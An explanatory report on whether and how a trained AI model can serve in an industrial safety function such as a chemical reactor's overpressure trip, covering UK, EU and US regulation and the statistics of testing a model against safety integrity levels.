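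The route map grades risk by the consequences of a failure and by how easily other equipment can detect it. It leaves out how often failures occur, because Adelard considers this hard to determine for AI. This grading can help ONR decide what to examine first, but an owner cannot use it to determine whether a particular trip meets SIL 2.

Adelard does not think existing AI standards are mature enough to be a solid basis for assessment, and it wants to discourage premature ones. It would rather the industry build up good practice and agree on principles, then break each principle into claims and the evidence needed to support them. It also warns that a system can satisfy every principle and still be unsafe.

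### Flexibility without an accepted measure

Goal-setting law clearly helps an owner who does not rely on the AI for safety. The chemical reactor's owner could run a trained model beside the conventional trip without waiting for ISO/IEC TS 22440, and explain to an inspector why the model cannot make the reactor less safe. If the law allowed only methods listed in a standard, the owner would have to wait, even if the model were likely to prevent accidents.

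ONR would also let companies start with strict controls while the AI's reliability is uncertain, then relax some of them if operating experience shows they are unnecessary. This suits waste sorting much better than a trip. If a sorting line handled 500 items a day and staff rechecked them all, they would have 3,500 results after a week. A trip that faces one demand every ten years would take 35,000 years to produce as many. The trip's owner would soon learn how often the model gives false alarms, but almost nothing about how often it misses a runaway.

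Flexibility helps much less once the owner wants credit for the model's risk reduction. ONR accepts that a risk assessment lacks a clear reference point when the requirements are incomplete. In HSE's own research, Chambers used a driverless factory vehicle as a worked example and gave an AI-based fault detector a failure probability of one in ten without deriving the figure. The figure was only illustrative, but an owner who did the same in a real assessment would have no good way to defend it if an inspector proposed three in ten, which would triple the estimated accident rate. Chambers warns that AI may make it harder for companies to show that they comply with the law.

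Without a benchmark, each owner also has to pay for an argument that a standard would otherwise supply. The second sandbox involved ten partner organisations and took seven months to examine two types of use, neither of which was approved. ONR says such work needs dedicated funding. It is considering payment by industry, a lighter form of review, and sandboxes that companies run themselves. A large nuclear operator could probably afford any of these, but a small chemical company might decide that the conventional trip was good enough.

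HSE hopes AI will cease to be novel, but that depends on benchmarks, which usually grow out of experience that companies still lack with trained models in safety functions. Adelard sensibly recommends starting with low-risk uses, but ONR cautions that lessons from one use may not carry over to another that depends more heavily on AI. Regulators would learn much about managing data and retraining from years of successful waste sorting, but they still wouldn't know how many runaways a trip that relies on a trained model would miss.

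## What European and American law requires

In the European Union, the reactor's owner would first have to determine whether the trained trip is "high-risk", because most of the requirements in the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, apply to AI systems in that category. A system can qualify as a safety component of critical infrastructure or of a product that other EU safety law already covers. Under American process safety law, which has no such category, companies are expected to follow good engineering practice whatever technology they use.

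In July 2026, the EU clarified the term "safety component" in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amends the AI Act. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. The trained trip meets the first test because its only purpose is to prevent a runaway. How the Act otherwise applies depends on the plant and on who supplies the trip.

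### The critical-infrastructure route

The Act's list of critical infrastructure covers digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It does not include chemical manufacturing, so AI in a reactor that makes paint resin is not high-risk by this route. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the European Commission's draft guidelines narrow the route further by requiring that a government has designated the company using the AI as a "critical entity" under a separate directive.

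The same trained trip could therefore be high-risk at a designated gas supplier but not at the chemical works next door, even if an explosion there would kill more people. The list makes more sense as protection for public services. *Recital 55* of the Act justifies it by the large-scale danger to life and the disruption to ordinary social and economic activity. Chemical plants with large inventories come under the Seveso III Directive instead, which obliges operators to prevent major accidents but does not mention AI.

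For plants on the list, the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples. An AI pressure sensor in a water supply is high-risk. An AI tool that predicts maintenance on a gas pipeline is not, because the existing safety systems keep working independently of it. The examples are less helpful for advisory systems. AI that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about shutdown procedures, but not if it flags the anomalies for a human operator to check, so the owner of an early-warning display at a power station could cite either example.

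### The product route

The product route applies if the AI is a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in the Act (or is such a product itself) and that law requires a third-party conformity assessment. In this assessment, an independent organisation called a notified body checks the product or the manufacturer's quality system.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of an AI system intended to predict runaway pressure and trigger a shutdown, which closely matches the trained trip. Another example is AI that monitors gas concentrations and commands a shutdown. The draft, dated May 2026, quotes the older definition of a safety component but already interprets it by intended purpose, as the July amendment now does. The Commission notes that the guidelines are not binding and that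 only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. It planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

The Pressure Equipment Directive is the relevant law for the reactor. It regulates vessels and the "safety accessories" that protect them. The EU's working group on pressure equipment interprets "safety accessories" to include any safety-related system that detects the rate of a chemical reaction and acts to avoid a runaway (*Guideline A-43*, 2016, in a copy from the French standards body UNM). The group had conventional instruments in mind, but the description also fits the trained trip.

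The directive sorts equipment into four hazard categories. Manufacturers can assess category I equipment themselves, but the higher categories involve a notified body. According to UNM's *Guideline B-33* (2016), the manufacturer of a complete safety chain must use either a category IV procedure or the procedure for the equipment that the chain protects. If the vessel holds 2,000 litres of flammable gas and liquid at up to 12 bar, its pressure times volume is 24,000 bar-litres, and category IV for dangerous gases starts at 1,000. A supplier who sold a trained trip for this vessel would need a notified body, so the trip would be high-risk.

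The answer is less clear if the owner builds the trip. The directive does not cover equipment that users assemble on their own site and under their responsibility, as is common in industrial plants. An owner whose engineers bought certified transmitters and a certified valve, then connected them to a model they had trained, could argue that nobody had placed a trained safety accessory on the market. The AI Act treats a company that develops AI for its own use as a provider, but the product route still applies only if there is a product that requires third-party assessment. The Commission's draft does not address this case, although engineers design most safety-instrumented functions for one particular plant.

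An AI controller is harder to classify than a trip. The amended Act excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The reactor's owner could argue that a controller failure would not do so because the fixed pressure trip prevents harm. But the European Commission defines endangerment as an increase in hazard, and a controller that causes more demands on the trip makes accidents more frequent. The Commission's draft also treats AI that only optimises combustion in a gas appliance as a safety component if the appliance's design means a failure could cause an explosion.

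### The duties and the missing number

If the trained trip is high-risk, the provider (usually the supplier) has to meet requirements before selling it. These four matter most for reliability.

| Subject | What the AI Act requires | What it could mean at the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, and test it against metrics and probability thresholds chosen beforehand | The supplier decides before testing how many missed runaways are too many |
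| Data (Article 10) | Use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors | The training records include runaways that begin with a stopped stirrer |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Let people understand the system's limits, override it and stop it safely | Operators know which catalysts the model was trained on |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life and declare it in the instructions | The instructions state the share of test runaways the model caught |

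None of these articles sets a numerical reliability target or mentions safety integrity levels. Article 9 comes closest because it makes the provider choose a threshold, but that only has to be appropriate for the system's purpose. A provider could choose 94% success on simulated runaways, pass its own test and declare the result. A notified body could reject 94% because a SIL 2 trip without a conventional backup needs more than 99.2%, but it would have to take that figure from the functional safety standards.

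The Pressure Equipment Directive requires safety accessories to be reliable and suitable for their duty, and to follow principles such as fail-safe design, redundancy and self-diagnosis. As a general rule, pressure-limiting devices must also keep brief surges within 10% of the maximum allowable pressure. This limits how far the pressure may rise when a device works, but the Directive sets no limit on how likely the device is to fail.

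The human oversight requirement needs careful interpretation for a trip, because stopping a trained trip removes protection, whereas stopping an AI controller and handing over to a conventional one normally makes the reactor safer. Under Article 14, overseers need a way to halt the system in a safe state, which for the reactor means a closed feed valve. A sensible design would therefore shut off the feed whenever someone disables the model, unless a conventional trip that is fast enough remains in service. The Act requires oversight in proportion to the risk and context, so it does not oblige a person to approve each trip in the minute before the vessel would burst.

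An owner who buys the trip is a deployer and has lighter duties than a provider: following the instructions, assigning competent people to oversee the system, monitoring it and keeping its logs. An owner who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. Retraining the model for a new catalyst could count as a substantial modification, unless the supplier planned for the change and assessed it in advance.

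The July amendment helps such an owner get information by requiring the original provider to describe known failure modes, give access for testing and hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance. This could partly overcome the trade-secret problem that ExamAI and Britain's nuclear regulator described. But a provider can avoid the obligation by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A company that sells general-purpose models would have good reason to include that restriction in its terms.

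### Dates after the 2026 amendment

As of December 2026, none of these high-risk duties applies yet. Under the original Act, they would have applied to critical infrastructure from August 2026 and to regulated products from August 2027. Lawmakers postponed both dates, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation starts to apply |
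| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where product law already gives equal protection, so that some AI Act duties can be limited |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for AI in regulated products, including pressure equipment |

The European Union also exempts systems that are already on the market or in service on the relevant date, until their design changes significantly. The exemption extends to later units of the same type and model, so a supplier who sold one trip function that uses a trained model in July 2028 could keep selling identical ones without meeting the new duties.

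The exemption could discourage maintenance. If a new catalyst made the model less accurate, the owner would want to retrain it, but the amendment does not settle whether retraining counts as a significant change in design, which would end the exemption. To keep the exemption, an owner might put off retraining and keep using a less accurate model. The Commission should address retraining in its guidelines.

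### Machinery and "self-evolving" behaviour

The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces a 2006 directive. At the reactor, it would be more relevant to an interlock that stops the stirrer when somebody opens the hatch than to the overpressure trip, because more specific law covers pressure. It matters most for systems such as a camera that stops a robot when a person comes near.

The Machinery Regulation is also the first EU machinery law to single out machine learning. According to the European Parliament, it requires third-party assessment for six categories of machinery and components. One category is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Another, according to Baker McKenzie (2025), is machines with such a system built in, unless the system has been sold separately. For these machines, the assessment covers only that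 system. Manufacturers cannot certify these components themselves and must have a notified body examine a representative product, verify a single unit or approve their whole quality system.

The regulation also sets technical requirements for control systems with self-evolving behaviour. The system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. Safety software must record data on its safety-related decisions and keep that data available for a year, which would help investigators work out why a camera missed a worker. Like the AI Act, the regulation sets no limit on how often a camera may miss a worker.

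Lawyers and engineers do not agree on whether a model is "self-evolving" if its training ended before installation. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, counts training as a form of evolution, which would put most machine learning components under the stricter rules even if they never learn in service. Intertek would gain business from this interpretation. There appears to be no official ruling on the question.

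The ordinary meaning of the words favours a narrower reading, because a frozen model behaves the same way until someone replaces it. Another part of the regulation also supports this reading. It requires the risk assessment to cover hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour during its life, and a frozen model has no intended evolution. But the narrow reading would leave the category nearly empty, since ISO/IEC TR 5469 does not allow learning in service for AI in a safety function. Lawmakers probably did not create a special procedure for products that hardly anyone would build, so the purpose of the category supports the broader reading. A cautious manufacturer should therefore plan for third-party assessment.

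The argument over the meaning of "self-evolving" makes little difference for many products at present. The regulation has a second list, which includes devices that detect people and logic units for safety functions, whether or not they use AI. Manufacturers may assess these products themselves only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. No such standard covers a trained person detector, so its manufacturer needs a notified body even if the model is frozen. The argument will matter more once a suitable standard exists.

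The July amendment also removed machinery from the part of the AI Act under which the high-risk duties apply directly, and told the Commission to write equivalent duties into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the removal because workers can die when AI that protects them fails. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French body concerned with occupational risks, regards the change as a reorganisation of duties whose effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Both can be right, since the Commission has not yet written the duties. From January 2027 until those duties apply, notified bodies will assess machine learning components against the Machinery Regulation's own requirements, without the AI Act's more detailed duties on data and accuracy.

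### Harmonised standards

EU product laws set requirements in general terms, such as "reliable", and leave the technical detail to standards. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission then lists them in the EU's Official Journal. A manufacturer who follows a listed standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence otherwise. Following the standard is voluntary, but a manufacturer who doesn't must prove compliance another way.

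An engineer designing a conventional guard interlock can follow harmonised machinery standards that explain how to calculate the reliability of its control circuit. There is no equivalent for a trained model in a safety function. In August 2026, EUROGIP reported that no harmonised standards on AI were yet available under the Machinery Regulation. The standards for the AI Act were also late. Publishing ISO/IEC TS 22440 would not be enough to fill the gap, because the Commission would also have to list a European version.

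Under the amendment, a high-risk system that follows the AI Act's harmonised standards will also be presumed to conform to the Machinery Regulation's AI requirements until machinery has its own AI standards, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. The Commission must also request standards that help manufacturers comply with both the AI Act and product law.

For pressure equipment, the nearest document is iTeh Standards' *FprEN 764-7*, the final draft of a European standard on pressure safety systems. It covers how to design and document safety-related measuring and control systems, and explains how the standard relates to the Pressure Equipment Directive. The owner could use it for the transmitters and valves around the model.

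Until AI standards are available, Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and to consider the state of science and technology, partly to avoid liability. For a trained trip, that would mean citing ISO/IEC TR 5469 and explaining why its methods are sufficient. The notified body, like the British inspector, would have to judge that explanation without a benchmark.

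A future harmonised standard would need a method for estimating the miss rate. Otherwise, a supplier could gain the legal presumption of conformity through good documentation alone.

### OSHA and good engineering practice

In the United States, the main rule is the 1992 process safety management standard of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). It requires employers to document that their equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices", known as RAGAGEP. It does not mention AI or prescribe safety integrity levels.

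The rule would also require the employer to analyse the hazards of the reactor's process and revisit the analysis at least every five years. The employer must regularly inspect and test emergency shutdown systems, sensors and interlocks, following good engineering practice. Before changing the process technology or equipment, the employer must assess the effect on safety, unless the change is a like-for-like replacement. Retraining a model would not count as like-for-like, because it can change the model's output.

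The OSHA rule covers more than 130 listed chemicals above certain quantities, and 10,000 pounds or more of flammable gases and liquids, but some runaway reactions involve neither. In 2002, the US Chemical Safety Board reviewed 167 serious accidents with reactive chemicals and found that more than half involved substances covered by neither the OSHA rule nor a similar environmental one. Employers outside the rule still have a general legal duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards.

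OSHA does not write the engineering practices itself. In 2000 it told ISA, the International Society of Automation, that it regarded ISA's standard for safety-instrumented systems as good engineering practice. The current version, ANSI/ISA-61511, is the American adoption of IEC 61511. An employer who follows it for a conventional pressure trip can therefore make a strong case to an OSHA inspector, but the American standard gives no more help with a trained model than IEC 61511 does.

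OSHA's 2016 guidance to its inspectors uses a definition of RAGAGEP from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry organisation within the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. Under that definition, good practice can be based on published technical reports as well as codes and standards. The reactor's owner could therefore cite ISO/IEC TR 5469, but the practice must also be generally accepted, which would be hard to show for a Class III model. OSHA also accepts a company's internal standards if they are protective enough, so the owner could write one for trained models, but would then have to defend its own choice of evidence.

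OSHA, ISA and CCPS do not appear to have published any method for deciding how much risk reduction a trained model provides. CCPS's guidance on layer of protection analysis does show what an owner would need to demonstrate. A protection layer counts only if it is independent of the event that starts the accident and of the other layers, can be audited, and works well enough, which normally means failing no more than one time in ten.

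The model that catches fast runaways could just meet this threshold and qualify as a layer, since its developers believe it catches more than nine in ten. ISA-61511 also allows companies to claim a risk reduction factor of up to ten for protection in the ordinary control system, without designing it as an SIS. An owner might therefore try to install the model there to avoid SIL requirements. An auditor could still object that the simulated test runaways left out stirrer failure. The model also might not be independent if an AI controller in the same system had started the runaway.

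### What is left to the owner

The greatest practical difference between the two systems is who has to be convinced before the model goes into service.

| Question | EU: trip sold as pressure equipment | EU: AI safety component for machinery | US: trip covered by OSHA's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the acceptable miss rate? | The supplier, subject to a notified body's assessment | The manufacturer, usually subject to a notified body's assessment | The employer, following ISA-61511 or another accepted practice |
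| Who must check the system before use? | A notified body | A notified body, if the component is self-evolving or no harmonised standard covers it | The employer's own reviewers |
| When do duties specific to AI begin? | 2 August 2028 | 20 January 2027 for self-evolving systems, with more by 2 August 2028 | The rule contains none |

An American owner could start using the trained trip once the company's own reviews were complete. OSHA does not approve such systems in advance, and an inspector might first examine this one years later or after an accident. That makes it easier to gain experience with AI, but an owner who overestimates the model may have no outsider to point out the mistake. In Europe, a notified body provides that check, which takes time and money, but its assessors also have no accepted way to measure the miss rate.

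The difference is smaller for owners who build their own systems. If a German owner assembled the trip on site and it fell outside the Pressure Equipment Directive, that directive would not require a notified body to examine the complete trip. The owner would still have to satisfy workplace safety law and, at a large enough site, the authorities that enforce the Seveso rules. Like an American employer, the owner would have to choose an acceptable miss rate and find evidence that the model meets it.

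## Can testing show that a trained model meets a safety integrity level?

Under every approach so far, the reactor's owner can claim risk reduction for a trained model only if somebody can estimate how many runaways it misses. The obvious way to estimate this is to test the model on many runaways and count the misses. Engineers disagree about whether such a count can measure the reliability of software and, if it can, which tests to include.

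### A share of the failure budget

*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) proposes treating an AI component as probabilistic and giving it part of the function's permitted PFD. Braband works for the railway manufacturer Siemens Mobility and Schäbe for the testing company TÜV Rheinland. They argue that machine learning resembles fitting a line to scattered points, so engineers should be able to estimate the probability of its errors. A SIL 1 function may fail on up to one demand in ten, a PFD of 0.1. They would allow 0.05 for the hardware and 0.05 for the AI.

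Their worked example is a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" using a single measurement. They assume that the measurements in each group follow a normal distribution and estimate the averages and spreads from samples. They can then calculate how often an object falls on the wrong side of the dividing line. Because estimates from samples can be wrong, they use pessimistic values and reserve half of the AI's allowance of 0.05 for the chance that even these are too optimistic, which leaves 0.025 for wrong classifications.

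The calculation works because Braband and Schäbe assumed they knew the shape of the distributions, but nobody knows that for a real reactor. They acknowledge this and challenge other researchers to consider points on a plane that an unknown rule has sorted into two groups. The researchers must say what assumptions would allow a safety argument that satisfies IEC 61508, and how to check those assumptions in practice. Braband and Schäbe write that if nobody can answer, at least some kinds of AI are unusable for safety functions.

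ISO/IEC TR 5469 cites their analysis and accepts a version of the idea. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, a statistical evaluation cannot give a hard upper limit on a model's error rate, but it can give a confidence interval if the test data are similar enough to the data the model receives in service.

The traditional view is that software errors are systematic and should not be given a failure rate. Braband and Schäbe accept this for ordinary software, and Khlaaf extends it to machine learning. But some reliability specialists reject it even for ordinary software. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, model protection software as having an unknown but fixed probability of failing on each demand, with the randomness coming from the demands.

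For the reactor, giving the model a failure rate is better, because otherwise the PFD calculation would leave out its misses. The developers would still have to investigate each miss.

### How many tests it takes

Suppose a model fails on a share p of demands, and testers try it on n independent demands. The chance that it handles all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the PFD is below p, the testers need a test that a model with a PFD of p would pass with a probability of at most 1 − C:

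(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the number of failure-free tests:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

The table gives the results for 95% confidence. The last column is for testers who decide beforehand to accept one miss.

| PFD to show | Upper limit of | Tests with no misses | Tests with at most one miss |
|---|---|---|---|
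| 0.1 | SIL 1 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.01 | SIL 2 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.001 | SIL 3 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 0.0001 | SIL 4 | 29,956 | 47,437 |

These figures apply if the model can use the function's whole budget. In the reactor trip, the hardware uses 0.0022 of the 0.01 that SIL 2 allows. The model has to stay below the remaining 0.0078, and showing that it does takes 383 tests without a miss. If the hardware left the model only a tenth of the SIL 2 budget, or 0.001, the developers would need 2,995 tests. A simulator that took a minute per runaway could run them in about two days.

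Published test results can be judged the same way. The model in the assurance case caught 940 of 1,000 simulated runaways, which shows with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 8% of runaways like those. This supports the claim that it catches nine in ten, but falls far short of SIL 2. The hydrogen study by Flehmig and colleagues had data from 32 experiments and simulations. Even if the team had kept all 32 for testing and the system had warned in time in every case, the result would only have shown a miss rate below about 9%.

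A model also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true PFD is 0.005, half the SIL 2 limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 tests without a miss. At 0.001, the chance is 74%.

Functions that act often need far more tests. Morikawa and Matsubara suggest using a method from IEC TS 62998-1, a standard for safety-related sensors. The method relates the permitted share of dangerous outputs to the permitted failures per hour and the rate of requests. A SIL 2 machine guard may fail dangerously up to once in a million hours. If people approach the machine ten times an hour, the guard may miss one approach in 10 million, and showing that would take about 30 million tests without a miss. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction: Why You Will Never Have Enough Images* (2024) compares the SIL limits with the data available for testing image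 classifiers. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that railways do not currently use AI in functions that need the higher SILs. A shutdown function in a process plant is an easier case because it faces few demands.

### What happens after a miss

Accepting one miss raises the number of tests needed for SIL 2 from 299 to 473, but the testers have to decide before they start whether to accept one. If they plan for 299 tests, see one miss and then extend the test to 473, a model with a PFD of exactly 0.01 has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

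Large tests can allow many misses. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) describes a stop-sign recognition model that must miss fewer than 149 in 100,000 images. With 148 misses, the testers could claim a miss rate below about 0.17% with 95% confidence. For a SIL 2 function whose testers planned for some misses, Bloomfield and Rushby are too pessimistic in calling the number of tests needed after failures "astronomical".

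After a miss, developers of ordinary software might repair the fault and start counting again from zero. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Littlewood and Wright showing that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume the repair changed nothing. Retraining a model to correct a miss also casts doubt on its earlier successes, because retraining can change any decision.

The retrained model also needs new test runaways, because if the developers add the missed runaway to the training data, the model may learn only that case. Even new tests provide weak evidence if developers can keep retraining and testing until a model passes. A model with a PFD of 0.01 passes a 299-demand test about once in 20 attempts, so a developer who tests ten such models has about a 40% chance of getting at least one pass. An assessor should ask to see the results of every attempt.

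### Which tests count

Bloomfield and Rushby explain that a statistical test is valid only if the demands are a random sample of those in real operation, the test equipment reproduces real conditions, and the verdict on each test is correct. For a SIL 2 trip, meeting these conditions is much harder than running 383 tests.

Real demands on a trip are probably independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider independence reasonable when demands are rare and both the system and its surroundings reset between them. Independence is more doubtful for simulated demands. If developers create 300 runaways by making ten slightly different versions of each of 30 scenarios, the model may respond to all ten in the same way. The 300 tests could provide little more evidence than 30 independent tests, which would show a PFD below about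 0.095, barely inside SIL 1. Developers must also count runaways instead of outputs, because a model that checks the reactor every second for ten minutes produces 600 outputs but faces only one demand.

Salako and Zhao also studied assessors who doubt that the tests are independent. Unless such an assessor starts with enough confidence in the system, they eventually become less confident as successful tests accumulate. This is probably because nearly identical tests would also be expected to produce a long run without failures. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) develops a cautious method that does not assume independence.

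Measured accuracy also depends on the mix of test cases. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. With cats and dogs in the proportions found in Germany, the figure is 90.7%. Wiesbrock proposes describing the operating conditions together with their probabilities and having software draw the tests from that description. He demonstrates this for automatic trains.

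TR 5469 suggests including rare but serious events in tests more often than they occur, in proportion to their risk. This helps testers find errors, but they then have to weight the results by the events' real frequencies before they can state a PFD.

Process plants have an advantage because their hazard assessments already estimate how often each cause of an accident occurs. If those estimates are rough, the owner can avoid depending on them by testing the model on each cause separately. Suppose the hazard assessment lists six causes of a runaway, and the model handles 383 independent examples of each without a miss. The owner can then claim with 95% confidence that the model misses fewer than 0.78% of runaways from those six causes, whatever their proportions. This takes 2,298 simulated runaways, which is feasible.

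However, running more tests does not cover causes missing from the list. If the model misses every runaway with an unlisted cause, those causes must account for less than 0.78% of all runaways for the system to meet SIL 2, even if the model catches all the others. The owner's claim therefore depends either on the hazard assessment and the simulator covering more than 99.2% of the runaways this reactor will have, or on the model recognising runaways that nobody thought to simulate.

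### Real runaways, simulations and old records

Starting a runaway in a full-size reactor to test its trip would be too dangerous. *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (2010) notes that even for conventional safety systems, full tests under real conditions can create more danger than they prevent. Waiting for 383 real demands instead would take about 38 years, even with a group of 100 similar reactors.

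Braband and Schäbe considered accepting AI on the basis of failure-free operation. They cite requirements of 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4, and say that companies find it hard to accumulate that many. Three million hours is about 342 years of operation for one reactor, or 14 years for a group of 25. Even those hours would be poor evidence for a trip that guards against runaway, because no runaway occurs in most of them.

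Old records usually don't show whether a reaction that started to heat up would have run away, because operators intervened and cooled the reactor. The records also come from reactors with different catalysts, sensors and cooling systems.

Simulation avoids these problems, and its output shows which cases end in a runaway. TR 5469 advises developers to check the simulator too, including whether it suits the purpose and how closely it reproduces real measurements. They cannot do this by counting alone, because showing with 95% confidence that the simulator misrepresents fewer than 0.78% of real runaways would require comparing it with 383 of them and finding no errors. With that many real runaways, they could test the model directly. Confidence in the simulator therefore has to come mainly from chemistry and laboratory experiments, which can explain why it should be right about cases nobody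 has observed.

Judging whether each simulated trip succeeded needs the same care. If the simulator underestimates the heat the reaction releases after the feed stops, it may score a trip as successful when the real vessel would have burst. If this happens in one runaway out of 100, a system with a perfect test result could still have a PFD of 0.01, before hardware failures are included. TR 5469 mentions comparing two versions of a system when the right answers are hard to obtain, but warns that two models trained on the same data are likely to share gaps.

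A valid result also applies only to the model and conditions tested. After a change of catalyst, the owner needs new simulations and another 383 tests for each cause. Operating experience would not reveal drift soon enough, so the owner would have to monitor the readings and the process for changes.

### Accuracy and spurious trips

Developers usually report accuracy, the share of all cases a model classifies correctly. Suppose the reactor has 200 harmless disturbances a year and one runaway every ten years. A model that never trips correctly classifies 2,000 of the 2,001 events in a decade, so its accuracy is 99.95%, but its PFD is 1 because it fails every time a trip is needed. The Bureau of Indian Standards text warns that a single measure can hide safety problems in this way, and that better accuracy is generally not enough to ensure functional safety.

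Developers can reduce the number of misses by lowering the threshold at which the model trips, but it will then trip on more harmless disturbances. A calculation like Braband and Schäbe's shows how quickly these false trips increase. Suppose the model gives each disturbance a danger score, and the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for harmless disturbances and 5 for runaways. The PFD in the table includes 0.0022 for the hardware.

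| Trip threshold | Runaways missed | Spurious trips a year | PFD of the whole function | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.3% | 0.3 | 0.025 | SIL 1 |
| 2.5 | 0.62% | 1.2 | 0.0084 | SIL 2 |
| 2.0 | 0.13% | 4.6 | 0.0035 | SIL 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.023% | 13 | 0.0024 | SIL 2 |

Lowering the threshold from 2.0 to 1.5 removes most of the remaining misses, but the PFD improves only from 0.0035 to 0.0024 because the hardware now causes most failures. The lower threshold also causes almost nine extra shutdowns a year. A better model reduces both the PFD and the number of spurious trips. If runaways had an average score of 6, a threshold of 3 would miss 0.13% of them and cause a spurious trip about once in four years.

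A supplier should therefore state the miss rate and the spurious trip rate at the same threshold, and fix that threshold before the final test. Otherwise, the supplier could advertise the miss rate at a threshold of 1.5 and the spurious trip rate at a threshold of 3.0.

Extra checks can also improve one rate without improving the other. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) describes simulations of a train that uses AI to detect signals in a shunting yard. The team ran 500 simulations for each combination of two safeguards. One safeguard accepted a detected signal only where a map showed a signal. The safeguards effectively prevented false detections, but the train could still run past a signal that the AI had missed. The likelihood of dangerous situations remained high, and using both safeguards gave worse results than using the map check alone.

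### Adding prior evidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and Bayesian methods combine that knowledge with the test results. The assessor first estimates how likely each possible PFD is (the prior), then updates that estimate after the tests.

The choice of prior can matter more than the tests. Salako and Muhammad calculated how many tests would support a 99% probability that software handles its next 46 demands. If the assessor starts by treating every PFD from 0 to 1 as equally likely, 4,602 tests without a failure are enough, or 9,229 with one failure. Salako and Muhammad then used conservative Bayesian inference, keeping only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of PFD and taking the worst case consistent with them. For one choice of ranges, dropping the prior's other assumptions raised the number of tests by about 40,000, to 46,861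 without a failure or 52,320 with one.

Strong prior evidence can reduce the amount of testing needed. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if a system has run for some time without failure and nothing else is known about it, it has about an even chance of running as long again without failure. But if assessors are already 95% confident that it has no faults, they can expect it to run about ten times as long again. This works for a carefully built conventional program but not for a typical neural network, in which some errors are normal.

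*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) therefore starts from a weaker belief, such as a given confidence that the PFD is below a certain value, based on evidence from the model's development. Salako and Zhao describe the simplest version. Suppose assessors have confidence θ that the reactor model misses no more than 0.1% of runaways. The most pessimistic prior consistent with this puts all of that confidence at exactly 0.1% and the rest just above the permitted 0.78%, where a bad model is hardest to detect. After n tests without a miss, their confidence that the model meets the limit is at least

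θ(0.999)ⁿ / [θ(0.999)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(0.9922)ⁿ]

The table shows how many tests raise this to 95%.

| Confidence before testing that the model misses at most 0.1% | Tests with no misses |
|---|---|
| 10% | 753 |
| 50% | 432 |
| 80% | 229 |
| 90% | 110 |

Good evidence from development could therefore reduce the number of tests needed by several hundred. At SIL 2 this matters little, because simulated tests take few resources to run, but it would matter more if each test were a laboratory experiment. The assessors would also have to justify their starting confidence, and there is little experience of how well careful training predicts a low miss rate.

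A single miss can reduce the assessors' guaranteed confidence to zero. If they have said only that the PFD is probably below 0.1%, the most pessimistic interpretation is that the model either is perfect or has a PFD of at least 0.1%. One miss rules out perfection, which leaves only the second possibility. According to Salako and Muhammad, assessors can avoid this if they have evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect. That should be easier to accept for a trained model than for conventional software, since few people would expect a trained model to be perfect.

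### Rating the technique instead of the model

Some engineers have tried to determine which SIL an AI technique could support without estimating its failure rate. In a method from 2024, experts listed 44 requirements, such as robustness, explainability and hazard analysis, and decided how far a system should meet each one at SIL 1, 2 and 3. A small neural network then finds the SIL whose profile most closely matches a developer's answers.

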